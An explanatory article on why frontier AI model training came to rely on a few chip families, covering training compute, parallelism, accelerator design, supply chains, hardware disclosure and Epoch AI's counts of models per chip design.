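# Why frontier AI training came to rely on a few families of chips

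## Training chips and how to count their designs

An AI accelerator is a processor built or adapted for the parallel arithmetic of neural networks. Examples include NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. In the early and mid-2010s, developers trained the largest AI models on many different processors, using each for only a few models. Since NVIDIA released its V100 in 2017, they have trained most of the largest models on a handful of NVIDIA and Google products, and recently on some from Amazon and Huawei. This change matters to governments that want to regulate AI through its hardware and to forecasters who estimate how much computing power future models will have.

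### What a training run computes

A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into a prediction, such as the next word. The prediction depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, of which there are often hundreds of billions. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) describe training as a loop in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty*. Developers usually start from random parameters, feed data through the model, measure how good its predictions are, adjust the parameters and repeat. The data enter as columns of numbers, which the model multiplies by matrices, or grids, of parameters. Each addition or multiplication is a simple step called a floating-point operation (FLOP), and a large model takes an enormous number of them. FLOP/s is the number of these operations that a chip performs per second.

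Nearly all of these operations belong to matrix multiplications. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020) reports that matrix multiplication accounts for 99.80% of the operations in one layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, but only 61% of the layer's running time. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) lists the other kinds of step in such a model as normalization and functions that act on one number at a time. These steps involve little arithmetic and spend much of their time moving data, so a training chip needs fast memory as well as fast multiplication.

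Matrix multiplication suits specialized hardware because it reuses its data. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes on the order of n³ operations on only about n² numbers, so larger matrices mean more work for each byte the chip fetches. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives figures for this ratio of operations to bytes. The H100, NVIDIA's flagship of 2022, can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory, so a program must perform about 300 operations per byte to keep the chip's arithmetic circuits busy. The dot product of two long lists of numbers takes only half an operation per byte. In a language model's main matrix products, the ratio roughly equals the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that one copy of the model processes together, which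 is usually well above 300 in training.

Training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a run, is about 6 × parameters × tokens for an ordinary language model. For each token, the forward pass, which produces the prediction, takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes twice as many operations. Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps public databases of AI models and chips, sets out this rule in *Estimation*. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a compute budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. By the rule, that is enough for about 15.6 trillion tokens.

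### Why one run needs thousands of chips

Training Llama 3.1 405B on a single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would take about 3,000 years, and the model would not fit in the chip's memory. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, calculate that the parameters, together with the extra data that training stores for each of them, would fill the memory of 102 H100s. They estimate that Meta would have needed many more chips to finish in 60 days, either 18,478 H100s or 39,829 of Google's TPU v5p chips. Meta actually used up to 16,384 H100s. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) refers to hundreds of thousands of GPUs for training a large language model.

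Engineers divide the work in several ways at once:

- In tensor parallelism, several chips share each matrix multiplication.
- In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group.
- In data parallelism, several copies of the model process different data and combine their adjustments after each step.

For most of Llama's training on 16,384 GPUs, eight GPUs shared each matrix multiplication, 16 of these groups in sequence held one copy of the model, and 128 copies ran in parallel (8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384). Sharing a matrix multiplication, called tensor parallelism, requires the fastest links, so Meta kept it within a server, where NVIDIA's NVLink connects eight GPUs. The rest of the traffic went over a slower data-center network. Because the copies have to combine their results at every step, a single failed chip can stop the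 whole run. Meta lists faulty GPUs and faulty GPU memory as the most common causes of interruptions.

### The parts of an accelerator and the software above them

An accelerator for training large models has matrix units, which multiply blocks of numbers in one step. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast memory made of stacked chips, sits beside the processor in the same package. The interconnect links many accelerators so that they can exchange data during a run. *How to Think About TPUs*, from How To Scale Your Model, describes the matrix unit of most TPUs as a grid of 128 × 128 small multipliers. Parameters sit in the grid while data flow through it, and each multiplier adds its product to the sum from its neighbor. GPUs descend from graphics processors and have a more flexible layout, but *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) likewise describes a modern GPU as a set of matrix-multiplying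 cores with a stack of fast memory. NVIDIA calls its matrix unit a tensor core, but Google uses "TensorCore" for a whole processor core that contains several matrix units.

The table compares the H100 with the TPU v5p. The TPU figures come from Google Cloud's *TPU v5p*, and the H100 figures come from the textbook and Meta's paper.

| | H100 | TPU v5p |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed | 989 trillion FLOP/s | 459 trillion FLOP/s |
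| HBM capacity | 80 GB | 95 GiB |
| HBM speed | 3.35 TB/s | 2.77 TB/s |
| Direct links | Any chip to any other, up to 256 chips | Each chip to six neighbors, up to 8,960 chips |

H100s and TPUs differ most in how the chips are linked. An H100 can send data to any other H100 in its group in one hop. A TPU has to pass data from neighbor to neighbor, but this wiring costs less and can connect far more chips.

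A software stack is the set of layers of code that turn a developer's description of a model into instructions for a particular chip. For NVIDIA's GPUs, the central layer is CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform and libraries. For TPUs, Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs* directs developers to JAX, a programming framework from Google. The stack also handles traffic between chips. Meta, for example, trained Llama with its own modified version of NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library. Google has wanted developers to be able to move models between kinds of chip. Its engineer Norm Jouppi says software compatibility is the most important benefit of BF16, the 16-bit number format of the second TPU generation, because the same model could train on ordinary processors, GPUs and TPUs with the same results.

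### Who designs, manufactures and buys the chips

Most companies that design accelerators do not manufacture them. NVIDIA, Google, Amazon and AMD rely on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all of the world's supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one part. TSMC's main packaging method is CoWoS, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes CoWoS capacity as essentially under TSMC's control. US export controls restricted Huawei's access to TSMC, and its Ascend chips now come from a separate manufacturing chain.

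Calling one company a chip's "designer" is somewhat simplified, because companies can share the design work. Google decides the TPU's overall architecture, but its partner Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. Amazon bought a chip designer, Annapurna Labs, and also works with the design firms Marvell and Alchip.

NVIDIA sells its chips widely, often through server builders such as Dell and Supermicro. Google and Amazon design in-house chips, mainly for their own data centers, but outside developers can rent them for training. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rents Google's TPUs and is probably the main user of Amazon's Trainium2. Chip ownership is therefore a poor guide to who trains on the chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* estimates who uses chips separately from who owns them.

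### The training-compute formula

Counting parameters and tokens gives the work that a model requires. The same quantity also follows from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. Chips lose the rest while they wait for memory or for one another. Epoch AI says large runs typically achieve 30–50%, and Meta reports 38–43% for Llama 3.1 405B. The space-computing paper gives a higher range, 40–70%. At 41% utilization, 16,384 H100s with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s each would take about 66 days to perform the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in Llama's budget.

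Outsiders use the formula to estimate training compute that a developer has not disclosed. OpenAI reported that it trained its image model ImageGPT for roughly 2,500 V100-days (a V100-day is one V100 chip running for one day). Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, for which the V100's peak is 125 trillion FLOP/s, and 30% utilization. The result is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Peak speed needs the most care because a single chip has several peak speeds. NVIDIA's data sheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H100, but only for matrices in which a fixed pattern of entries is zero. The peak for ordinary matrices is half that. Lower precision also raises the peak. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, trained it on one V100 for a week but didn't report the number format or whether they used the matrix units. Epoch AI notes that these missing details alone could change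 the estimate by a factor of four.

New chip designs enter the formula mainly through peak speed, which has contributed less to growth than the number of chips or the training time. Epoch AI estimates that, among the ten largest models at each point since 2018, chip speed grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, training time by 1.53 and the number of chips by 1.69. Utilization appears to have grown by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but the evidence is thin, covering only 22 models.

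Adding up different chips requires a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines by peak 8-bit speed. A TPU v7 has about 2.3 times the H100's 8-bit speed, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit reflects published specifications rather than speed in practice, and the result can depend on which specification is used. Google Cloud lists 459 trillion 8-bit floating-point operations per second for the TPU v5p, while the DeepMind textbook lists 918 trillion for 8-bit integers. The H100's figure is roughly 1,980 trillion, so a TPU v5p counts as either 0.23 or 0.46 of an H100.

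### Four meanings of concentration

A chip design is one specific product, such as the V100, the H100 or the TPU v5p. A chip family is one designer's successive designs that share a software stack, such as NVIDIA's data-center GPUs or Google's TPUs. The number of designs depends on whether variants are counted separately. NVIDIA's H200 is an H100 with more and better memory, and Epoch AI's sales estimates combine the two. The H800 and H20, which belong to the same family, are variants that NVIDIA made for China under export controls.

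"Concentration" in training chips can mean any of the following:

- few designs, so that developers train most large models on the same products
- few families, so that most training code depends on a few software stacks
- few designers, so that a few companies decide what chips exist and who may have them
- few factories, so that the supply passes through a few plants, whatever name is on the chip

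The number of chip families a developer uses usually changes with the number of designers, because a designer tends to keep one main stack for training. The numbers of designs and manufacturers can change separately. Suppose a developer that has trained only on H100s adds the TPU v5p. It now uses two designs, two families and two designers, but still one manufacturer. TSMC makes the H100, and the research firm SemiAnalysis reports that TSMC has also made every TPU through the fifth generation, with HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix since the second. An earthquake in Taiwan could interrupt the supply of both chips. If the developer had added NVIDIA's newer B200 instead, only the number of designs would have risen.

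### Fewer designs, or more models on each?

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The threshold rises as models grow, and a model keeps the label after larger ones overtake it. Epoch AI's wider group of notable models includes any model that advanced the state of the art, drew many citations, had over a million monthly users, cost over a million dollars to develop or has historical importance.

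Developers have had many accelerators to choose from, with over 180 listed in Epoch AI's hardware database. By Epoch AI's count, they trained an average of 2.1 frontier models on each design older than the V100 and 9.3 on each design from the V100 onward. The average could have risen because developers used fewer designs after 2017 or because they trained more models overall. Suppose developers train 20 models on ten designs, an average of two. The average rises to ten if they train the next 20 models on two designs, which narrows the range of chips. It also rises to ten if they train the next 100 models on ten designs, which leaves the range as wide as before.

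## What landmark models were trained on, by their developers' own accounts

The most direct evidence of which chips trained a model is its developer's own description of the run, usually in a research paper or a system card, the document a company publishes with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. The fullest descriptions give the chip design, the number of chips and the training time. The table lists sixteen well-known runs in order of publication.

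| Year | Model | Training chip | Number | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Google's image network | Server CPUs | 16,000 cores | 3 days |
| 2012 | AlexNet | NVIDIA GTX 580 | 2 | 5–6 days |
| 2016 | AlphaGo, first version | GPUs, design not stated | 50 | 3–4 weeks for its first network |
| 2016 | Google's translation system, English to French | NVIDIA K80 | 96 | 6 days, then 3 of refinement |
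| 2017 | Transformer, larger version | NVIDIA P100 | 8 | 3.5 days |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | GPUs, design not stated | 64 | 3 days; 40 for a larger version |
| 2017 | AlphaZero | TPU v2, with TPU v1 to play games | 64 and 5,000 | 700,000 steps |
| 2018 | ELMo | NVIDIA GTX 1080 | 3 | 2 weeks |
| 2018 | BERT, smaller version | TPU | 16 | 4 days |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | NVIDIA V100 | Not stated | Not stated |
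| 2022 | PaLM | TPU v4 | Up to 6,144 | 64 days |
| 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | TPU v4 | "A large fleet" | Not stated |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | NVIDIA H100 | Up to 16,384 | 30.8 million chip-hours |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | TPU v5p | Several groups of 8,960 | Not stated |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | GPUs, design not stated | Cluster of 200,000 | Not stated |
| 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | TPU, generation not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

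### Before the V100

The oldest run in the table used no accelerators. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes a Google network that learned to recognize faces and cats from 10 million unlabeled YouTube frames. It had a billion parameters, while other large networks at the time had about 10 million. Google split each copy of the network across 169 servers with 16 processor cores each and ran five copies on different parts of the data. Each copy sent its adjustments to a set of central servers without waiting for the others, so a slow machine delayed only one copy. This asynchronous method suited a large pool of ordinary servers, where some machine is always slow or broken.

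*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton of the University of Toronto, describes AlexNet, the image classifier that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. They trained it on two NVIDIA GTX 580s, graphics cards sold for video games, with 3 GB of memory each. The network was too big for one card, so they put half of its neurons on each and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. The right label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The researchers wrote that the network's size was limited by the memory of current GPUs and by how long they were willing to spend on training. They expected to get better results simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

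Hardware similarly shaped Google's translation system. According to *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), a basic English–French model took about six days to train on 96 K80 GPUs. Twelve copies trained asynchronously on separate machines, which works out to eight GPUs per copy. Each copy's layers were placed on different GPUs, and a layer could start before the layer below had finished only if it read the sentence in a single direction. Google therefore let only the bottom layer of the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, read in both directions. If every encoder layer had done so, Google could have used only two GPUs at a time for that part of the model.

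By then Google had its first TPU, but used it only to run the finished translator. On a test of 6,003 sentences, one TPU machine took 384 seconds, compared with 1,322 for CPUs and 3,028 for a machine with a K80. The TPU did most of this work in 8-bit integers, while Google trained the model in full-precision floating-point numbers.

DeepMind's Go programs also played on TPUs before they trained on them. The first AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, trained on 50 GPUs through Google Cloud. Its first network, which learned to predict expert moves, took four weeks to train according to the *AlphaGo tutorial slides*, though the developers elsewhere gave about three. This version played on 176 GPUs. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* reports that the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 played on 48 TPUs. The paper introduces AlphaGo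 Zero, which learned entirely from games against itself and needed only four TPUs to play.

AlphaGo Zero's neural network was trained on GPUs, but its successor AlphaZero, which was applied to chess, shogi and Go, was trained on TPUs. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that 5,000 first-generation TPUs played the games the network learned from, while 64 second-generation TPUs adjusted the network. Both jobs were part of training, and almost 99% of the chips were playing games. A database that lists one chip per model could reasonably name either generation, but the second generation is the better answer for most purposes because those chips adjusted the network.

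The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all later large language models, came from a much smaller run. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) describes training on one machine with eight P100 GPUs. The smaller version took 12 hours and the larger one 3.5 days. To compare its cost with that of earlier translation systems, the paper applies the training-compute formula, with an estimate of each GPU's sustained speed in place of peak speed and utilization:

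- Transformer, larger version: 8 P100s × 9.5 trillion FLOP/s × 302,400 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP
- Google's translation system, English to French: 96 K80s × 2.8 trillion FLOP/s × 518,400 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The older system therefore took about six times as much computation. The paper's comparison used speeds for the K40, K80, M40 and P100 GPUs. Translation researchers had used all four designs within a few years, and all four came from NVIDIA. NVIDIA also made the cards used to train AlexNet, whose developers released their GPU code under the name cuda-convnet. Before the V100, developers who trained on GPUs used a variety of designs, but mostly from one chip family.

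### From BERT to Llama

In 2017, NVIDIA released the V100, its first chip with matrix units, and Google introduced a second TPU generation that could train models as well as run them. Developers still used small and miscellaneous hardware for a while. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) collects the figures that developers gave for several language models. ELMo, one of the leading models of 2018, trained for two weeks on three GTX 1080s, which were again video game cards. Later that year, Google trained the smaller version of BERT on 16 TPU chips and the larger version on 64, taking four days for each. NVIDIA then reported training a BERT model in 3.3 days on 64 V100s, so two chip families could already do the same job in a similar time.

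OpenAI reported in its 2020 paper on GPT-3 that it trained the model on V100 chips, which were part of a high-bandwidth cluster provided by Microsoft. It did not report the number of chips or the length of the run, but it gave the total computation as about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. At 30% of its peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s, a single V100 would need about 97,000 days to do that much computation, so the run could have taken 97 days on 1,000 chips or about ten days on 10,000. The total number of chip-days is enough to estimate the cost of GPT-3, but not how large a cluster OpenAI needed.

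Google trained PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, on two groups of 3,072 TPU v4 chips, called pods, according to its 2022 paper. Each pod held a complete copy of the model, and the two copies trained by data parallelism over the data-center network. Google used both pods for 1,200 hours and a single pod for another 336, or about 64 days in all. It reported utilization of 46%.

Meta reports that it trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s in one of its production clusters, which had 24,000. It had trained the first two generations of Llama on a cluster for its researchers. The model's documentation lists 30.84 million H100-hours, equal to 78 days if all 16,384 chips had worked throughout. Over one 54-day period, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. The run took roughly 1.7 million times as much computation as training the larger transformer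 of 2017.

Google has trained its Gemini models on its own chips, called TPUs, but has disclosed more about some models than others. According to the Gemini 1.0 report (2023), it trained the series on TPU v4 and v5e chips, and used "a large fleet" of TPU v4 chips in several data centers for Ultra, the largest model. The Gemini 2.5 report (2025) describes synchronous training on several 8,960-chip pods of TPU v5p, again in more than one data center. The model card for Gemini 3 Pro, from later in 2025, states only that Google used TPUs, without specifying which version.

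### From available machines to training clusters

The number of processors sometimes fell. It went from 16,000 CPU cores to two graphics cards within a year, and the transformer needed fewer GPUs than the translation system it outperformed. The clearer change was in how developers matched models to machines. In 2012 and 2016, they took the machines they could get and fitted the model to them. AlexNet has two halves because the cards had 3 GB of memory, and Google's translator read mostly in one direction because that kept more GPUs busy. ELMo's three gaming cards also look like equipment a research group already had, although developers of that period rarely explained their choice of chip.

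By 2020 companies were building machines specifically to train AI models. Microsoft announced that year that it had built a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs for OpenAI. OpenAI later said that it and Microsoft's cloud division had designed a supercomputer "from the ground up" for OpenAI's work. Google designed the TPU v4 pod, which directly links thousands of chips, as a single system. The AI company xAI built a cluster called Colossus to train its Grok models.

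These clusters were usually built to train more than one model. Meta used only about two-thirds of one cluster for Llama 3.1 405B, and it trained the smaller Llama 3.1 models on H100s as well. A company that buys tens of thousands of one chip has good reason to train its next few models on them too. That alone would raise the number of models trained on each chip design, even if the company had considered many designs before buying.

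Training also shifted from asynchronous to synchronous methods. Google's 2012 network and its 2016 translator trained asynchronously and could tolerate machines of uneven speed. Le and colleagues pointed out that in synchronous training, where all copies of a model wait for one another at each step, one slow machine delays the entire process. PaLM, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 all trained synchronously. Mixing fast and slow chips in such a run leaves the fast ones idle part of the time unless the developer divides the work unevenly. Clusters built from a single chip design avoid that problem, whichever company makes the chip.

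### Disclosure for the models of 2025 and 2026

Developers of the most capable models began to withhold hardware details before 2025. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) states that it omits the hardware and training compute for competitive and safety reasons. Anthropic's model card for Claude 3 (2024) names two cloud providers, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, and three software frameworks, but no chip. Both clouds rent out NVIDIA GPUs as well as their owners' in-house chips, so the providers' names do not reveal which chips were used.

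xAI's announcement of Grok 4 (2025) gives the size of the Colossus cluster, 200,000 GPUs, but not the GPU design. That figure is for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practices on problems and receives a score for its answers. It does not cover the earlier stage, when the underlying model was trained on text. OpenAI said in February 2026 that it had trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, with NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized system of 72 linked GPUs, but it did not give the number of racks or the training time.

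In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (June 2026) reviewed public information about the main laboratories. They found that Anthropic and OpenAI each had public links to NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, but that neither company disclosed which chips had trained which model. This still seems right as a description of the two companies' general practice, although OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.3-Codex is an exception.

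The table leaves out Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 because the review came out before them, and a list of each developer's chip suppliers isn't enough to fill the gap. Anthropic uses several chip families, for example, but that doesn't show which of them it used to train Fable 5.2, or whether it used different chips for different stages. Given its record, Google very likely trained Gemini 4 on TPUs, but any claim about which TPU design it used would be a guess.

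### What a list of famous models can support

Developers' commercial interests affect what they disclose about their training chips. Google rents out TPUs, so naming them in a Gemini report also advertises them. A company that depends on scarce chips or negotiates with several suppliers has reasons to stay quiet. Older models are therefore better documented than new ones, and Google's models are better documented than those of its closest competitors. The gaps are largest for recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI, where a change of chip family would matter most.

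Disclosure is also incomplete among open models. Ríos and colleagues examined about 4,000 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A program searched each model's description, code and any linked paper for signs of particular chips. It found no sign of the training hardware for more than 40% of the models, and linked 1,581 of 3,876, or 41%, to NVIDIA. The NVIDIA figure may be too high, because the program counted a mention of CUDA as strong evidence for NVIDIA, and such a mention may only mean that the published code can run on NVIDIA's GPUs. The most downloaded models are also often small, so the result describes disclosure among open models in general better than disclosure about the largest training runs.

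Famous models would not be a fair sample even if their developers' accounts were complete. People remember AlexNet and the transformer for their ideas, and both used modest hardware for their time. The table also mixes models that were among the largest of their year with smaller ones. By Epoch AI's count, developers used NVIDIA's A100 for 85 notable models up to mid-2025, more than any other chip, yet the table includes no A100 runs.

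Since 2020, every run in the table with a named chip has used a data-center product from NVIDIA or Google, and the gaming cards and CPU servers used in earlier runs no longer appear. The table does not show that the number of designs fell. The seven runs since 2020 used at least four designs (the V100, TPU v4, H100 and TPU v5p), about as many as the named designs in the runs before 2018. Landmark models tend to be trained on new chips, so a short list of them will include many designs even if most other developers are training on the same two or three.

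## Counts of models and papers per chip design

Databases cover far more training runs than a list of famous models does. In March 2025, Epoch AI combined its database of AI models with its database of chips to find out how long developers had kept using each chip design for frontier models. The averages given earlier, 2.1 frontier models per design before the V100 and 9.3 from the V100 on, come from this analysis.

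### Frontier lifespans

Epoch AI defined a chip design's frontier lifespan as the time from its public release to the publication of the last known frontier model trained on it. It matched frontier models to their chips and looked up the chips' release dates, excluding consumer graphics cards such as NVIDIA's GTX and RTX series. The resulting list had 14 commercial designs, seven of them older than the V100.

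Epoch AI could measure a chip design's lifespan only once it had ended, so it excluded designs that developers had used for a frontier model published in the previous seven months. This left all seven older designs and five of the seven newer ones.

| | Before the V100 | V100 and newer |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial designs used for frontier models | 7 | 7 |
| Average number of frontier models per design | 2.1 | 9.3 |
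| Designs with a finished lifespan | 7 | 5 |
| Median lifespan | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| Shortest and longest lifespan | 0.6 and 3.7 years | 2.3 and 4.5 years |

The averages are numbers of models per design, not designs per model. Developers trained nearly every frontier model on a single design. Epoch AI found only four models trained on more than one, and counted each under every design it used.

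The seven-month rule is less reliable than Epoch AI's 95% figure suggests. Epoch AI chose the rule because, among designs from the V100 on, 95% of the gaps between consecutive frontier models on the same design lasted seven months or less. It concluded that developers are unlikely to return to a design after a longer gap. But the seven designs averaged 9.3 models each, which means about 65 models and 58 gaps, so about three gaps must have lasted longer than seven months before another frontier model appeared. Five designs had gone unused for more than seven months when Epoch AI did its analysis. Developers had therefore left a design for that long about eight times and returned about three times. As Epoch AI acknowledges, some of the five finished lifespans may turn out to be too short. Developers also often publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it, which causes a smaller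 error in the opposite direction.

### Why the average rose

The average number of models per design rose by a factor of 4.4. Developers used the newer designs for about 1.5 times as long, so the number of models per year of use rose by a factor of about three. This estimate is rough because it combines average numbers of models with median lifespans, and two of the newer designs have no finished lifespan. Given the shortest, median and longest lifespans in the table, the average lifespan could have grown by a factor of 1.2 to 2, which would mean the number of models per year of use grew by a factor of 2.2 to 3.7.

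This threefold rise probably reflects mainly an increase in the number of frontier models, rather than a narrower choice of designs. The number of commercial designs did not fall, since seven are older than the V100 and seven are newer. Developers trained about 65 frontier models on the newer designs in just under eight years, or more than eight a year, but only about 15 on all the older designs. If those 15 came out over six years, or 2.5 a year, the growth in the number of models would be enough to explain the whole rise.

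Equal totals don't show how many designs developers were using at any one time. For the newer designs, the five finished lifespans add up to between 17 and 19 years. Over a period of nearly eight years, that averages a little over two of these designs in use at once, and two more came into use toward the end. The earlier period has no matching estimate because Epoch AI's write-up does not list the 14 designs or date the older models.

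The result also depends on the dividing line. Epoch AI put it at the V100 because it saw that chip as the start of large-scale industrial training, and the V100 was also NVIDIA's first chip with matrix units. The choice is reasonable, but another line could give a much smaller contrast. If the V100 accounted for 15 of the 65 newer models, for example, moving it to the older group would change the averages to 3.8 and 8.3 and reduce the factor from 4.4 to 2.2. Google's TPU v2 came out in the same year as the V100, and Epoch AI does not state in its write-up which group it belongs to.

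### What the frontier counts leave out

Leaving out consumer cards hides much of the variety of the early years. The University of Toronto trained AlexNet on the GTX 580, and other developers trained some of the largest image and speech models of 2014 and 2015 on three more cards, the GTX Titan, Titan Black and Titan X. If models trained on all four cards qualified as frontier models, the number of older designs would rise from seven to eleven, and the count would show a fall after all. Epoch AI left these cards out because they matter little for future large training runs. That is reasonable for a forecast but makes the analysis less useful as a history of what developers used.

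Splitting or merging variants of a chip also changes the count. Epoch AI's hardware database lists versions of one chip separately, such as the H100 that plugs into a standard server slot and the H100 built for NVIDIA's own server boards. Treating more of these variants as separate designs lowers the average number of models per design. It can also change a design's measured lifespan, because variants can have different release dates. NVIDIA released the V100 in 2017, but the version with 32 GB of memory came out in March 2018.

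The totals in the March 2025 write-up are inconsistent. One passage gives 149 frontier models for the 14 designs, while another gives 88, of which 64 have known chips. The averages imply about 80, counting a model once for each design it used. The 64 may cover only models from the V100 period, since it is close to the 65 implied for the newer designs, but that is a guess and would not explain the 149. These inconsistencies are unlikely to account for a rise as large as 4.4-fold, but the averages are less exact than their decimal places suggest.

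Epoch AI could not identify the chips behind 24 of the 88 models. It narrowed down the plausible designs and concluded that 15 of these models could not affect the lifespans, leaving nine, about 10% of the total, that might. But all 24 could affect the number of models per design. The average for the seven newer designs would be 12.7 instead of 9.3 if developers trained all 24 on them, and the number of designs would rise if developers trained some on other chips.

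Some of the chips listed for models are also only inferred. OpenAI did not disclose the hardware it used for GPT-4, for example, but Epoch AI's hardware database lists GPT-4 among the models trained on the A100. Training compute, which determines whether a model counts as a frontier model, can be just as uncertain. When a developer reports no details, Epoch AI estimates training compute from the model's benchmark scores. It considers its most speculative estimates accurate only to within a factor of 30.

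The lifespan analysis counted the top ten models as frontier models, but Epoch AI now reserves the label for the top five. Anyone who repeats the calculation with Epoch AI's current list will therefore start with fewer models and get different averages. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) also used the top-ten rule. It found similar growth in training costs with the top three, five and twenty, but did not test how the rule affects the number of models per chip.

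Cottier and colleagues estimated training costs for 41 frontier models published between October 2015 and December 2023. Developers had trained 19 of these, nearly half, on Google's TPUs and 22 on other chips, so frontier training in those years depended on at least two software stacks.

### Notable models by chip and year

Epoch AI's wider group of notable models is large enough to follow individual chip designs from year to year. Epoch AI has published running totals for six designs up to August 2025, and the yearly numbers in this table are the differences between those totals.

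| Chip | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to August) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA P100 | 1 | 2 | 0 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 3 |
| NVIDIA V100 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 13 | 22 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| TPU v3 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 15 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 44 |
| NVIDIA A100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 25 | 34 | 11 | 2 | 85 |
| TPU v4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 11 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 26 |
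| NVIDIA H100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 17 | 6 | 24 |

NVIDIA released the P100 and the V100 about a year apart, but developers used the P100 for three notable models and the V100 for 68. This difference supports Epoch AI's choice of the V100 as a turning point, at least among NVIDIA's chips.

After that point, the most used chip in the table was the V100 until 2021, the A100 in 2022 and 2023, and the H100 from 2024. Developers kept using older designs for years after newer ones came out. They used two of the six designs in 2019 and 2020, but five in 2023, when they trained another ten notable models on the V100 even though the A100 had been out for three years. The leading chip's share of the models in the table was 55% in 2019, 42% in 2021, 63% in 2023 and 50% in 2024, with no steady trend toward a single design.

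A new chip also takes time to appear in the data. NVIDIA released the A100 in May 2020, and the first notable model trained on it came out about 11 months later. For the H100, the delay was about 14 months. A large part of a chip's time at the frontier can therefore pass before anyone publishes a model trained on it.

The table covers only six designs, so it doesn't show the total number developers used. It also understates Google's share in the most recent years because it omits designs such as the TPU v5e and v5p. Epoch AI's lifespan analysis gives a fuller count for notable models. Epoch AI used a similar test, for designs unused for six months, and found 17 with finished lifespans. Eight were older than the V100, and nine were the V100 or newer, so here too the number of designs did not fall.

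Among the nine newer designs, the median lifespan for notable models was 2.1 years (range 0.3 to 6.5), compared with a median of 3.9 years for frontier models. The median was lower for notable models, even though they include every frontier model in the analysis, because developers of smaller models tried a wider range of chips and soon gave some of them up. Since 2017, models below the frontier have used a greater variety of chips than frontier models have.

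These counts depend on which models Epoch AI decides to include. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses the same data, cautions that the list is selected manually and is not a census of AI models. Epoch AI uses citations as one of its criteria, which favors developers who publish papers. The table's total fell from 54 models in 2023 to 34 in 2024, perhaps partly because of growing secrecy and probably also because the table leaves out newer chips.

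### Research papers that name a chip

Research papers provide a much larger sample than models do. The investment firm Air Street Capital and the search company Zeta Alpha count openly available AI papers that cite the use of particular chips, and publish the results in the State of AI Report's *Compute Index*. In 2024, NVIDIA's chips appeared in 44,389 papers, according to Air Street Press' *91% of AI papers used NVIDIA in 2024*. Google's TPUs appeared in 1,702, Apple's chips in 604, chips from six startups in 586 and AMD's in 264.

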